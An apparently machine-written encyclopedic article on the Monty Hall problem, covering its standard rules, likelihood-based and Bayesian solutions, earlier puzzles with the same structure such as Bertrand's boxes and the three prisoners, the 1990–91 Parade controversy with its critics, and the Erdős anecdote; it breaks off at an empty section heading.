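# The Monty Hall problem: the puzzle, the dispute over its answer, and its use in teaching probability

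## The puzzle, its answer and the probability needed to follow it

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle about a game-show contestant who must decide whether to switch doors. It is named after Monty Hall, the longtime host of the American television programme *Let's Make a Deal*. The best-known version appeared on 9 September 1990 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with many American weekend newspapers, where the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a question from a reader, Craig Whitaker. She advised the contestant to switch. Tierney's *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (1991) reports that, by her estimate, about 10,000 people wrote to her, most of them to disagree. She was right under the rules readers usually assume, because switching then wins two times in three, which can be proved using only fractions.

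*The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (Gill, 2010) reproduces the question as *Parade* printed it. There are three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The player picks a door, say door 1. The host, who knows what is behind each door, opens another door, say door 3, revealing a goat. He then offers the player door 2. The question ends, "Is it to your advantage to switch your choice?"

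### The standard rules

That wording is not quite enough to fix an answer. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, find four gaps in it. The question does not give the chance that the car is behind each door. It describes a host who opened a door and revealed a goat, without adding that he had to. It does not explain how he chooses when both of the other doors have goats behind them, and it does not commit him to offering the switch every time. Mathematicians usually fill the gaps with what are now the standard rules:

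1. The show's staff place the car at random, so that each door has a 1/3 chance of hiding it.
2. The host knows where the car is.
3. After the player has picked a door, the host always opens one of the other two, and always one with a goat behind it.
4. He always offers the player the chance to switch to the remaining closed door.
5. If both of the other doors have goats behind them, he chooses between the two at random.

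The host can always obey the third rule. The player's door hides at most one of the two goats, so at least one is behind the other two doors. The calculation below depends on the fifth rule. Fallis and Lewis point out that if the host tosses a coin to choose between two goats, he has to hide the toss from the player, who could otherwise learn something about the car from the fact that he had a choice.

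Fallis and Lewis defend these rules as the ordinary way to read a puzzle, which is to assume that what happens in the story happens every time and that possibilities with no stated chances are equally likely. Devadas and Lehman (2005) adopt much the same list in *Introduction to Probability*, their lecture notes for computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but admit that it reads a lot into Whitaker's letter. In notes for a later version of the course, also titled *Introduction to Probability*, Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024) call the assumptions axioms. Anyone who accepts them must accept what follows from them, but a different set of host rules can make switching win always or never. Both sets of notes also have the player pick a door at random, which makes no difference here because the car's position is already random and the player in this example always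 picks door 1.

### Three cases

With door 1 picked, there are only three places the car can be, and each has the same chance.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Player stays with door 1 | Player switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Wins the car | Gets a goat |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Gets a goat | Wins the car |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Gets a goat | Wins the car |

Switching wins in two of the three cases. A player who switches loses only if the first pick was the car, which happens one time in three.

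The first row contains two outcomes, since the host may open door 2 or door 3 when the car is behind door 1. A player who picks door 1 therefore faces four possible outcomes, which are not equally likely. The host's random choice splits the first row's probability of 1/3 into two outcomes of 1/6 each. The other two outcomes have probability 1/3 each, and switching wins in both, so it wins with probability 2/3. It is easy to treat the four outcomes as equally likely and get 1/2 instead. Devadas and Lehman warn against this mistake in the full version of the game, where the player may pick any door and switching wins in six of the twelve outcomes.

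### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The table covers every game in which the player picks door 1, but the player in Whitaker's question also knows that the host has opened door 3. Using that knowledge requires conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. To calculate it, one takes only the cases in which the second event happened and finds the share of them in which the first happened too.

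Border (2021), in *Conditional Probability, Trees, and Bayes' Law*, introduces conditional probability with an urn that contains equal numbers of red, white and blue balls. The chance of drawing a red ball is 1/3. Suppose a friend draws a ball, looks at it and, when asked whether it is blue, truthfully says no. This rules out a third of the possible draws. Half of the remaining draws are red, so the conditional probability of red is 1/2.

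Evidence often fits several explanations, some better than others, and three terms help keep track of them. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In everyday English "likelihood" simply means probability, but in statistics it has this narrower meaning.

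In *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, the statistician Rosenthal (2008) gives the example of two sisters, Alice and Betty, who are equally likely to be the one in the shower. Alice always sings in the shower, and Betty sings a quarter of the time. Someone is singing. Each prior is 1/2, and the likelihood of hearing a song is 1 for Alice and 1/4 for Betty. Alice is therefore four times as probable as Betty, and since the two posteriors must add up to 1, they are 4/5 and 1/5. Counting gives the same result. In eight showers, four by each sister, Alice sings four times and Betty once, so four of the five songs are Alice's. Rosenthal calls the general rule the proportionality principle, which says that if the alternatives start out equally likely, their posteriors are proportional to their likelihoods.

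For priors that may differ there is a slightly more general rule, the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Odds compare probabilities with each other as parts of a whole, so that odds of 4:1 mean four parts to one, or 4/5 and 1/5. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

### The calculation

The hypotheses are now the three positions of the car, and the evidence is that the host has opened door 3. *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle* would be a fair description of what comes next, and

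 the paper of that name, *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox* (2020), sets the game up as an ordinary statistical problem in which the host's choice of door is the data and the car's position is the unknown.

Before the host does anything, the prior odds on doors 1, 2 and 3 are 1:1:1. The likelihoods come straight from the rules.

If the car is behind door 1, the host has two goats to choose from and opens door 3 half the time, so the likelihood is 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, because he may not open the player's door or reveal the car, so the likelihood is 1. If the car is behind door 3, he never opens it, so the likelihood is 0.

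Multiplying the prior odds, 1:1:1, by the likelihoods, 1/2:1:0, gives 1/2:1:0, or 1:2:0 in whole numbers. The car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1, and it cannot be behind door 3. As probabilities, these odds are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (2024), one of several treatments that use this method, notes that the calculation is short because the equal priors cancel, leaving only the likelihoods to compare.

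Readers who prefer to work with probabilities throughout can follow Fallis and Lewis, who multiply each prior by its likelihood and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

| Car is behind | Prior | Likelihood that the host opens door 3 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, the probability that the host opens door 3, and dividing each of them by 1/2 gives the last column. The likelihoods do not add up to 1, and need not, because each assumes a different location for the car. Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, cautions against confusing likelihoods with posteriors. If the car is behind door 2, the host is certain to open door 3, but once he has opened door 3, the probability that the car is behind door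 2 is 2/3.

The same result is perhaps easier to see by counting games. Wilcox asks people to imagine 30 games, but 300 gives rounder numbers. Suppose the player always picks door 1 and the car is behind each door in 100 games. When the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 2 in 50 games and door 3 in the other 50. When it is behind door 2, he always opens door 3. When it is behind door 3, he always opens door 2. So he opens door 3 in 150 games, and switching wins 100 of them. By symmetry, switching also wins 100 of the 150 games in which he opens door 2. Switching therefore wins 200 of the 300 games, which agrees with the table of three cases.

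### Why the two doors are not equally likely

Most people who first meet the puzzle say that switching makes no difference, because two closed doors remain and each must have a 1/2 chance. The crudest form of this reasoning assumes that any two options are equally likely. In Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*, Patrick Onghena, who studies statistics and scientific methods at KU Leuven, answers it with the example of a die. A roll gives either a one or another number, but those two outcomes are not equally likely.

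A much better argument for the same conclusion does not depend on counting options. Doors 1 and 2 started out equally likely, at 1/3 each, and the host has since ruled out door 3. He was going to reveal a goat wherever the car was, so seeing a goat cannot be a reason to prefer door 2 to door 1. If there is no reason to favour either door, they must still be equally likely, so each has probability 1/2. Fallis and Lewis describe the procedure behind this reasoning, which they found in an educational video about a different puzzle. It gives each hypothesis its prior probability, eliminates whatever the evidence rules out, and rescales the rest. It is also called naive conditioning, because it ignores how the information came to light.

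This argument is right that the doors started out equally likely, that door 3 is ruled out, and that the host could have revealed a goat in any case. Its mistake is to conclude that his action was equally likely whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The host opened door 3 specifically, which he was certain to do if the car is behind door 2 but had only an even chance of doing if it is behind door 1. His choice was therefore twice as likely if the car is behind door 2, and since the two doors started out equally likely, the odds are now 2:1 in favour of door 2.

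The equal-chances argument is that the car is behind door 1 in 100 of the 300 games and behind door 2 in another 100, so the two doors are equally likely. But in 50 of the games with the car behind door 1, the host opened door 2. The player cannot now be in any of those 50 games, so they have to be excluded, as do the games with the car behind door 3. All 100 games with the car behind door 2 remain.

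The argument also uses the evidence inconsistently. It rules out door 3 because the host opened that particular door, but compares doors 1 and 2 using only the vaguer fact that he revealed a goat somewhere. Neither fact gives a probability of 1/2 if used throughout. Someone who knew only the vaguer fact, perhaps because they could not see the door number, would have a likelihood of 1 for each of the three doors. Door 1 would stay at 1/3, and the other unopened door would have 2/3.

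Striking out and rescaling worked for the urn. The friend would have answered "no" for any red or white ball, so the likelihoods were equal. The method is safe when the surviving hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, but that condition needs checking each time.

The chances are also even for someone who does not know which door the player picked. The philosopher Christopher Pynes, interviewed by Scientific American, imagines a viewer who turns on the television late, sees two closed doors and knows nothing else. This viewer cannot tell which door has the 1/3 chance and which has the 2/3, so a random pick between them wins half the time. The player sees the same two doors but knows which one the host was not free to open.

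Wilcox attributes wrong answers in his study to what he calls likelihood neglect. He argues that people recognise that the host was more likely to open the door he did if the car is behind the other door the contestant didn't choose, but do not raise their probability that the car is there.

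## Earlier versions of the puzzle, 1889 to 1989

In his 1889 textbook *Calcul des probabilités*, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem with the same structure as the odds calculation for the three doors. In both, one hypothesis makes the evidence certain, one gives it an even chance and one rules it out. According to *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand's Box Paradox* (2021), a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, Bertrand's paradox anticipates both the Monty Hall problem and a puzzle about three prisoners that came between them.

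### Bertrand's boxes

Bertrand imagined three boxes that look the same from outside. Each has two drawers, with a medal in each drawer. One box contains two gold medals, another contains two silver medals, and the third contains one of each. Someone picks a box at random, so the chance of having the mixed box is 1/3. They then open one of its drawers at random and find a gold medal, which rules out the box with two silver medals. The chance of having the mixed box is still 1/3, although it can seem to have risen to 1/2 because only two boxes remain possible.

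Counting the medals gives a different answer. There are six, and each is equally likely to be the one in the open drawer. Three are gold, and two of those share a box with another gold medal, while the third shares a box with a silver medal. The medal in the closed drawer is therefore gold with probability 2/3, and the chance of having the mixed box is still 1/3.

Bertrand showed that the answer 1/2 leads to a contradiction. Allen Downey's *Bertrand's Boxes*, which reproduces the French text with a translation, quotes the key step: only two cases remain "whatever medal one finds there". If finding a gold medal raised the chance of the mixed box to 1/2, finding a silver one would too, by symmetry. Since one or the other must turn up, the person would know before opening a drawer that the chance was about to become 1/2. But in 300 repetitions they would pick the mixed box about 100 times, and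 opening drawers afterwards could not raise that number to 150.

Downey thinks Bertrand got the right answer for the wrong reason, because opening a drawer can change a probability. His example has three drawers in each box. The first box has three gold medals, the second three silver, and the third two gold and one silver. Finding gold raises the chance that the box is the mixed one from 1/3 to 2/5. This is correct, but it does not refute the argument as Bertrand put it, because evidence cannot be certain in advance to raise a probability. In the same example, finding silver lowers the chance to 1/4. Gold turns up five times in nine and silver four times in nine, so the average chance after opening a drawer is 5/9 × 2/5 + 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/3, the same as at the start.

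Bertrand also offered a count closely resembling the one of 300 games with doors. If one drawer is opened in each of 300 boxes, 100 of each kind, the boxes with two gold medals show 100 gold medals and those with two silver medals show none. The number of mixed boxes that show gold varies by chance. Bertrand said only that the total number of gold medals shown should be below 200, so that more than half of them come from boxes with two gold medals. On average, though, 50 of the mixed boxes will show gold, so the fraction is 100 out of 150, or 2/3.

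### The three prisoners

Martin Gardner, who wrote the Mathematical Games column in *Scientific American*, brought the prisoners problem to a wide readership in October 1959. In *Probability and Ambiguity* (1959) he described it as "now making the rounds", so he apparently did not invent it.

Three men, A, B and C, are under sentence of death. The governor draws one name from a hat, pardons that man and tells only the warden. A asks the warden for the name of one other man who will die. He proposes that the warden say C if B is pardoned, say B if C is pardoned, and flip a coin to choose between the two names if A is pardoned. The warden objects that A would learn something by seeing whether he flips a coin, so A suggests that he answer the next morning. The warden agrees, and in the morning he names B.

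A is delighted. Only he and C are left, so he thinks his chance of a pardon has gone up from 1/3 to 1/2. He taps the news to C on a water pipe, and C, reasoning the same way, is equally pleased. Gardner's answer, printed the following month, was that A still has a chance of 1/3 and C now has 2/3. He listed four cases:

| Who has the pardon | Warden names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | B | 1/3 |
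| B | C | 1/3 |
| A | B | 1/6 |
| A | C | 1/6 |

Once the warden has named B, only the first and third cases remain, and the first is twice as probable as the third.

Gardner's story becomes the Monty Hall problem when the car replaces the pardon and the goats replace the two executions. Prisoner A corresponds to the door the player picked, because the warden will not tell A his own fate and the host will not open the player's door. The warden knows who has the pardon, as the host knows where the car is. Naming B corresponds to opening door 3, which leaves C as door 2. The warden's coin toss corresponds to the rule that a host with two goats to choose from picks at random. Gardner's story also includes the need to hide the toss, which Fallis and Lewis raise for the game show.

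Bertrand's boxes fit the same pattern, with a random drawer in place of a person who knows the answer.

| Puzzle | Evidence | Certain if | Even chance if | Impossible if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand's boxes | The open drawer shows gold | Both medals are gold | The box is mixed | Both medals are silver |
| Three prisoners | The warden names B | C has the pardon | A has the pardon | B has the pardon |
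| Monty Hall | The host opens door 3 | The car is behind door 2 | The car is behind door 1 | The car is behind door 3 |

Unlike the game-show contestant, who can switch doors, prisoner A cannot change places with C. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, point out that the solver must find a probability in the prisoners' puzzle but make a decision in the game-show puzzle. Gill (2010), in *The Three Doors Problem...-s*, says the prisoners' puzzle has the same mathematical structure as the conditional-probability version of the doors problem. He traces the history from Selvin's game show back through Gardner to Bertrand, but the resemblance does not prove that anyone borrowed from an earlier puzzle. Gardner's column discusses Bertrand's problem about drawing a random chord in a circle and does not mention his box problem.

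The coin matters more than Gardner's explanation in words suggests. He argued that the warden can always name someone other than A who will die, so his answer has no influence on A's chances. But suppose the warden named B whenever B was going to die, without flipping a coin. He would then name B if either A or C had the pardon. Hearing B's name would raise A's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2, the same as C's, and A would be right to be pleased. Hearing C's name would mean that B had the pardon and A would die. The table of cases does take the coin into account, because it divides A's 1/3 into two sixths.

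Gardner had a recent reason to be careful about such details. In May he had asked readers for the probability that a man with two children, at least one of them a boy, has two boys. Many replied that the answer depends on how one learns about the boy. If someone chooses a family at random from all two-child families with at least one boy, the answer is 1/3. If someone chooses a family at random from all two-child families and reports the sex of a randomly picked child, the answer is 1/2. Gardner accepted the correction and built the October column around problems of this kind.

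He began that column with an observation he credited to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that experts blunder more easily in probability than in any other branch of mathematics. One of his examples was Leibniz, who believed that two dice are as likely to total 12 as 11. There are two ways to throw 11, since either die can be the five, but only one way to throw 12. Leibniz counted outcomes without checking that they were equally likely, and prisoner A makes the same mistake.

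The statistician Frederick Mosteller made the story less grim in his 1965 collection *Fifty Challenging Problems in Probability*. In his version, reproduced in Zarebski's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), a parole board will release two of three prisoners. A considers asking a friendly warder to name one of the others who will go free, but decides against it because he believes the answer would cut his own chance of release from 2/3 to 1/2. His chance would in fact stay at 2/3. A's reasoning repeats Bertrand's contradiction, since he expects his chance to fall whichever name he hears. Mosteller leaves out the coin, so the solver has to assume that the warder has no preference between B and C. Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem* lists another 1960s version, by the biologist John Maynard Smith in *Mathematical Ideas in Biology* (1968).

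### Selvin's boxes and car keys

Steve Selvin, a biostatistician at the University of California, Berkeley, added the game show to the puzzle in a letter entitled "A Problem in Probability", which *The American Statistician* printed in February 1975. The letter was mostly a comic dialogue. *All of Monty* (Zayana and Boyer, 2023) reprints the dialogue and describes how the real Monty Hall would hand a member of the audience $100, offer to take it back in exchange for whatever was in a box, and then raise the cash to make the choice harder. Selvin's "Monte Hall" bargains in much the same way.

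One of three boxes, A, B and C, contains the keys to a new Lincoln Continental. The contestant takes box B. Monte offers $100 for it, then $200, then $500, and the contestant refuses each time. Monte then opens box A, saying he is doing the contestant a favour, and it is empty. He announces that the contestant's chance is now 1/2 and offers $1,000. The contestant proposes instead to trade box B for box C, and Monte replies, "That's weird!!" In this version the host expresses the intuition that the two remaining boxes are equally likely, and the contestant thinks of switching.

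Selvin solved the puzzle by listing the equally likely combinations. The keys can be in any of three boxes and the contestant can choose any of three, which makes nine combinations. In three of them the contestant has chosen the box with the keys, and trading loses. In the other six the host has to open the only empty box left, and trading wins. The chance of winning by trading is therefore 6/9, or 2/3.

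Selvin's second letter, *On the Monty Hall Problem* (August 1975), gave the puzzle its present name. In it he reported that several correspondents had told him his answer was incorrect. He replied by stating two assumptions that the dialogue had not mentioned: the host knows where the keys are, and if both boxes left on the table are empty, he picks one of them at random.

He then gave a second solution, using conditional probability. To find the chance that the keys are in box B, given that the contestant chose B and the host opened A, he divided the probability of all three events by the probability of the last two:

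(1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3) ÷ (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3

The left side of the division sign gives the probability that the keys are in B (1/3), the contestant chooses B (1/3), and the host opens A rather than C, which is also empty (1/2). The right side gives the probability that the contestant chooses B (1/3) and the host opens A (1/2). This second 1/2 is averaged over the keys' possible locations, and it follows from A and C being interchangeable. Keeping box B therefore wins one time in three, and trading it for C wins two times in three.

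Selvin presented this as another way to reach the same result, but the two solutions need different assumptions. The list of nine covers every game, and trading wins six of them even if the host has a favourite box. The second solution is about a contestant who has seen the host open box A in particular, and it fails unless the host chooses at random when he could open either of two boxes.

### The replies to Selvin

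Not all of Selvin's correspondents thought he was wrong. D. L. Ferguson generalised the puzzle to *n* boxes, of which the host opens *p* empty ones before the contestant switches to one of the rest. Selvin printed Ferguson's formula for the chance of winning by switching:

(*n* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − *p* − 1)]

The formula is the product of two probabilities. The first choice is wrong with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. If it is wrong, the keys are in one of the *n* − *p* − 1 other boxes that are still closed, and the contestant picks the right one with probability 1/(*n* − *p* − 1). With three boxes and one opened, the formula gives 2/(3 × 1), or 2/3.

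With 13 boxes and one opened, the chance of winning by switching is 12/(13 × 11), or about 8.39%. Keeping the first box wins 1/13 of the time, about 7.69%, so switching still helps slightly. Mitzenmacher, in *The Monty Hall Problem*, simulated a playing-card version of this case on a computer, in ten runs of a million games each. Switching won 8.39% of the games and staying won 7.68%.

The advantage grows as the host opens more boxes. To make his answer easier to accept, Gardner had imagined that A draws one card from a full deck and someone then turns up 50 others, none of them the ace of spades. With *n* = 52 and *p* = 50, Ferguson's formula gives a 51/52 chance that the other face-down card is the ace.

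Another correspondent, Benjamin King, pointed out that the solution depends on assumptions about how Monty Hall behaves. He observed that the prior is not the only subjective probability in a decision problem. The likelihoods here are also subjective, because they depend on what one believes about the host. Mueser and Granberg credit several writers of 1991 and 1992 with first recognising how important it is to specify the host's protocol, the rule for what he does in every situation, including those that did not occur. King had recognised much of this in 1975, although Selvin's short report does not show how far he developed the idea.

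Monty Hall also wrote to Selvin, on 12 May 1975, and the show's website gives the full text of his letter on a page called *The Monty Hall Problem*. Hall said that he was no student of statistics problems but had found a "big hole" in the argument, which was that a contestant who has seen an empty box cannot exchange his own. He correctly wrote that the contestant's chances do not become even but "remain what they were in the first place", one in three, and that the opened box only makes it seem otherwise. He warned that if Selvin ever came on the show, there would be "no trading boxes after the selection". Hall did not add that the other box must then have a chance of two in three, though under his rules no contestant could have used that fact. Selvin quoted part of the letter and said that he could not have put it better himself.

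So people with an interest in statistics were already rejecting the correct answer 15 years before vos Savant printed it. Selvin did not say how many had written or who they were, but readers of *The American Statistician* probably had some training in the subject. Zayana and Boyer note that Selvin's first letter attracted little attention outside a circle of specialists until the puzzle reappeared in *Parade*.

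Barry Nalebuff presented the puzzle to economists in *Choose a Curtain, Duel-ity, Two Point Conversions, and More* (1987), the second instalment of his puzzle column in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Economics Network's *Classroom Ideas from the Journal of Economic Perspectives* quotes his aims for the column. He chose some puzzles to stimulate research and others to help with teaching, and hoped all would provide "quality distractions during seminars".

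## The Parade columns and the letters against them, 1990 to 1991

Marilyn vos Savant was already famous for her *Guinness Book of World Records* entry under "Highest IQ", which her *Parade* column mentioned every week, when she received Craig Whitaker's question. She answered him in September 1990 and returned to the puzzle on 2 December 1990, 17 February 1991 and 7 July 1991. Oliver d'Pug's *The Monty Hall Problem* collects the text of all four columns.

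### The four columns

The September answer was a few sentences long. Vos Savant gave the first door a 1/3 chance and the second a 2/3 chance, then asked readers to imagine a million doors. The player picks door 1, and the host, who always avoids the prize, opens every other door except number 777,777. She suggested that the player would surely switch. The first pick is right once in a million games, and in all the others the prize is behind the door the host has left closed. The example makes the host's knowledge hard to overlook, but it does not prove anything to a reader who thinks that any two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. Some readers later made that same claim about the last two doors of the million.

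In December she printed three letters, all from people with doctorates. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, told her "You blew it!" and asked her to confess her error. Scott Smith of the University of Florida wrote that the country had enough mathematical illiteracy without "the world's highest IQ propagating more". Barry Pasternack also thought she was wrong but was kinder, telling her that the problem had stumped many of his academic colleagues too.

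She replied with a shell game. A reader puts a finger on one of three shells, one of which covers a pea, and vos Savant lifts an empty shell from the other two. She can do this wherever the pea is, so, she argued, the chance that the pea is under the finger is still 1/3. Gardner had argued in much the same way about the warden, and her argument has the same gap, because it works only if she is equally likely to lift either shell when both are empty. Her other argument in that column, the count of three cases, does not need this condition. She wrote it out as six games, three with switching and three with staying.

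The February column included another nine hostile letters, none of which, as printed, contains any reasoning about the doors. E. Ray Bobo of Georgetown University asked how many irate mathematicians it would take to change vos Savant's mind. Charles Reid of the University of Florida recommended a standard textbook on probability. Everett Harman of the US Army Research Institute remarked that if all those PhDs were wrong, the country would be in very serious trouble. Vos Savant also printed a letter from a supporter, Seth Kalson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who admitted that he and most of his colleagues had at first thought she was wrong.

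"But math answers aren't determined by votes," she replied (quoted in Weiner, 1995, *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*). She restated the most important condition, that the host always opens a losing door on purpose, and said that anything else would be a different question. She then asked readers to imagine that a UFO lands on the stage after the host has opened his door, and that the host asks a little green woman who gets out to point to one of the two closed doors. Like Pynes's late television viewer, the woman will be right half the time, because unlike the contestant she did not have the host's help. *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy* (Posner, 1991) quotes her explanation of the uproar, that people are shaken "when reality clashes so violently with intuition".

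In the same column, vos Savant asked mathematics classes across the country to test the answer with a penny and three paper cups. One student, as host, would hide the penny under a cup chosen by throwing a die, and another, as contestant, would choose a cup the same way. The host would then deliberately lift a losing cup from the other two. Each class was to play 200 games without switching and 200 with switching. On average, the contestant should win about 67 games without switching and 133 with switching. Chance would rarely move either total by more than about 13, so a class that followed the instructions was very unlikely to get a misleading result.

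In her July column, vos Savant reported that nearly everyone who had run the trials by hand now believed in switching, as did about 97% of those who had written computer programs. Eloise Rudy of Furman University reported 14,800 games, played by the pupils of 25 teachers, most of whom had expected the opposite result. Two scientists at the Los Alamos National Laboratory programmed a million trials, and switching won 66.7% of them. One eighth-grade mathematics teacher still refused to believe in switching, despite having data that clearly supported it.

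### Where the critics' reasoning failed

Sachs argued that once one door is shown to be a loser, the probability of either remaining door becomes 1/2, "neither of which has any reason to be more likely". His mistake was naive conditioning. He used only the fact that a door was shown to be a loser and left out how the host came to choose it, which is the reason to favour door 2.

Another correspondent compared the doors to a race between three equally good horses. If horse 3 drops dead 50 feet from the start, the correspondent argued, the other two have an even chance each, and nobody would gain by moving a bet from horse 1 to horse 2. This is correct about the race, because horse 3's chance of dying did not depend on which of the other two was faster. The correspondent's mistake was to treat the host's opening of a door as the same kind of event, when the host knows where the car is and which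 door the player has picked.

In *Why You Should Always Switch*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from a 2021 book, the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes this letter and corrects its comparison by adding God, who announces after the bet on horse 1 that horse 3 will not win. God could have ruled out horse 2 and did not, so switching to horse 2 starts to look sensible. But Pinker's version also needs a rule that God never rules out the horse that carries the bet. If God named one of the two losers at random, he would name horse 3 half the time whether horse 1 or horse 2 was going to win, so the two horses would still have equal chances.

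### What the letters show about experts

In July 1991, Tierney reported vos Savant's estimate of 10,000 letters. He also wrote that almost 1,000 of the critics had signed as holders of doctorates, and that many of the critical letters were on the letterheads of mathematics and science departments. The figure of almost 1,000 presumably also came from vos Savant, since Tierney named no other source and nobody else had the mail.

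In her February column, she wrote that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities were against her answer, and that nine out of ten readers disagreed overall. Later writers have exaggerated these figures. In *The Drunkard's Walk*, as quoted on the programmer Jeff Atwood's blog, Leonard Mlodinow writes that 92% of Americans agreed she was wrong, but that figure covers only letters from the general public. The website Priceonomics says that all of the more than 10,000 letters called her incompetent, which cannot be right if about a tenth of the writers agreed with her.

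For 92% and 65% to average out at about 90%, only about 7% of the letters can have come from universities. Among 10,000 letters, that would be roughly 700, with fewer than 500 of them hostile, or about half the number of critics with doctorates. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because "nine out of ten" is a round number, the percentages are five months older than the total, and many people with doctorates work outside universities. But the 1,000 or so critics with doctorates were probably not all professors.

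The percentages describe only readers who felt strongly enough to write, so they don't show what proportion of mathematicians got the puzzle wrong. Readers who thought a famous columnist was misleading the public had a good reason to write, while those who agreed with her had little. The gap between the public and the universities might mean that training helped, or only that academics who agreed with her were more willing than other readers to write and say so.

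The same problem affects the July figures, which may overstate how many people changed their minds. Of the letters from people who had not tried the experiment, 56% of those from the public now favoured switching, up from 8%, and 71% of those from academic institutions, up from 35%. Some people certainly changed their minds, but different people may have written in different months. By July, readers who still disagreed had seen three columns and perhaps a child's homework on the problem, and may have been less likely to write.

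The printed letters were excerpts from a selection of those sent. In July 1991, *Monty on the Front Page* (Alexander, 1991) started a discussion of the affair on Usenet, an early network of online forums. One participant, Jan Willem Nienhuys of Eindhoven University of Technology, looked up the nine February critics in an international directory of mathematicians and the membership lists of three American societies, and could not find five of them. The five may still have been mathematicians, since nobody has to join a society, though a doctorate and a university address do not prove it. Nienhuys also pointed out that vos Savant had printed only a sentence or two from each letter, so some writers might have raised a sounder objection that readers never saw.

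That possibility matters because the question did not state all the rules, and a critic could fairly have objected that the host was free to withhold the offer. Weiner did object to this, and assumed his letter had been lost in the pile. Vos Savant insisted in July that the great majority of her correspondents understood the conditions perfectly. Only she and her staff had read the mail, but the letters that contain an argument support her, because Sachs and Smith both accepted that the host reveals a loser and then miscalculated.

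The letters do show that people with advanced training also made the error. Sachs was a professional mathematician, and vos Savant listed a research mathematical statistician at the National Institutes of Health among her critics. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard specialist in probability who had published on the puzzle, told Tierney that his own first reaction to similar problems had been wrong "time after time". Measuring how common the error is among people who did not write in requires experiments.

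### Sachs, Adams and Erdős change their minds

Sachs told Tierney that he had written to vos Savant again to say he was "now eating humble pie", and that as a penance he had vowed to answer everyone who wrote to castigate him. He called the episode "an intense professional embarrassment". Tierney describes him as one of the few critics who admitted the error, and says that most of the academics who changed their minds did not write a retraction. Vos Savant reported that half of the readers whose letters she had printed had written to say they had changed their minds. Both accounts can be true, since critics whose names had appeared in *Parade* had a strong reason to write again.

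Cecil Adams, who wrote a question-and-answer column called The Straight Dope, made the same mistake in print. A reader in Madison, Wisconsin, sent him vos Savant's first answer and asked whether the odds were really one in two. Adams said they were and called vos Savant's million-door example "pretzel logic". Another reader, Robert Johanson, corrected him. Johanson wrote that resolving never to switch is the same as having no option to switch, so it wins one time in three, and switching must therefore win two times in three.

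Adams conceded, with some complaints about unstated assumptions. He explained the answer with the same ace of spades example as Gardner, in which a dealer looks through the other 51 cards before turning over 50 of them. Several readers rejected this too. One argued that the dealer's chance of holding the ace falls with every card he turns over, until it is one in two. That would be right if he turned the cards over without looking and happened to miss the ace. But a dealer who looks first can always find 50 cards that aren't the ace, so turning them over doesn't make him less likely to hold it.

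Adams then described a version in which the player may open either door 1 or both of the others. Anyone would choose the two doors, and the host's offer to switch gives the player the same choice, except that he opens one of the two first.

The most famous doubter is Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,400 papers and knew a great deal of probability theory. His friend Andrew Vazsonyi, who taught decision analysis to business students, tells the story in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist* (Vazsonyi, 1999). He writes that Erdős was staying with him in 1995 when Vazsonyi mentioned the puzzle and its answer, expecting to move on to something else. Erdős replied, "No, that is impossible, it should make no difference."

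Vazsonyi showed Erdős a decision tree, a diagram with a branch for each possible course of the game. Erdős was not satisfied and wanted a straightforward reason. Vazsonyi had none. He had first thought that switching made no difference, and only the tree had persuaded him otherwise. He told Erdős to put on his earphones and listen to his music. An hour later Erdős came back irritated and demanded to know why he should switch. Vazsonyi then ran a computer simulation with pictures of a host who smiled when he kept the Cadillac and cried when he lost it. Over 100,000 games without switching, the host smiled about two-thirds of the time. Erdős reluctantly accepted the result but objected that he still did not understand the reason. A few days later he telephoned to say that the mathematician Ron Graham had explained it and that he now understood. He repeated the explanation to Vazsonyi, but Vazsonyi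 could not follow it.

Vazsonyi's *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem* gives a second version that is almost the same, except that the simulation simply "convinced him". In both versions, Erdős was upset because nobody would tell him why, and Graham finally did.

Popular retellings tend to differ from Vazsonyi's accounts. Mlodinow writes that Erdős rejected a "formal mathematical proof", grew angry and gave in only after watching hundreds of simulated games. Pinker lists Erdős among the people who objected to vos Savant's column, although Erdős and Vazsonyi's conversation took place four years after her last column on the subject and neither of Vazsonyi's accounts mentions Erdős writing to her. Pinker also says that only the simulation convinced him, and leaves out Graham. In *The Bob Hope of mathematics*, a review of two biographies of Erdős, Gottlieb (1998) calls the simulation a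 revelation, although Erdős accepted the answer reluctantly. Kucharski, in *When 'Proof' Isn't Enough*, gets the date right but says Erdős reasoned that two doors must mean a 50/50 gamble. He may well have thought so, but Vazsonyi did not record his reasoning.

### Objections after 1991

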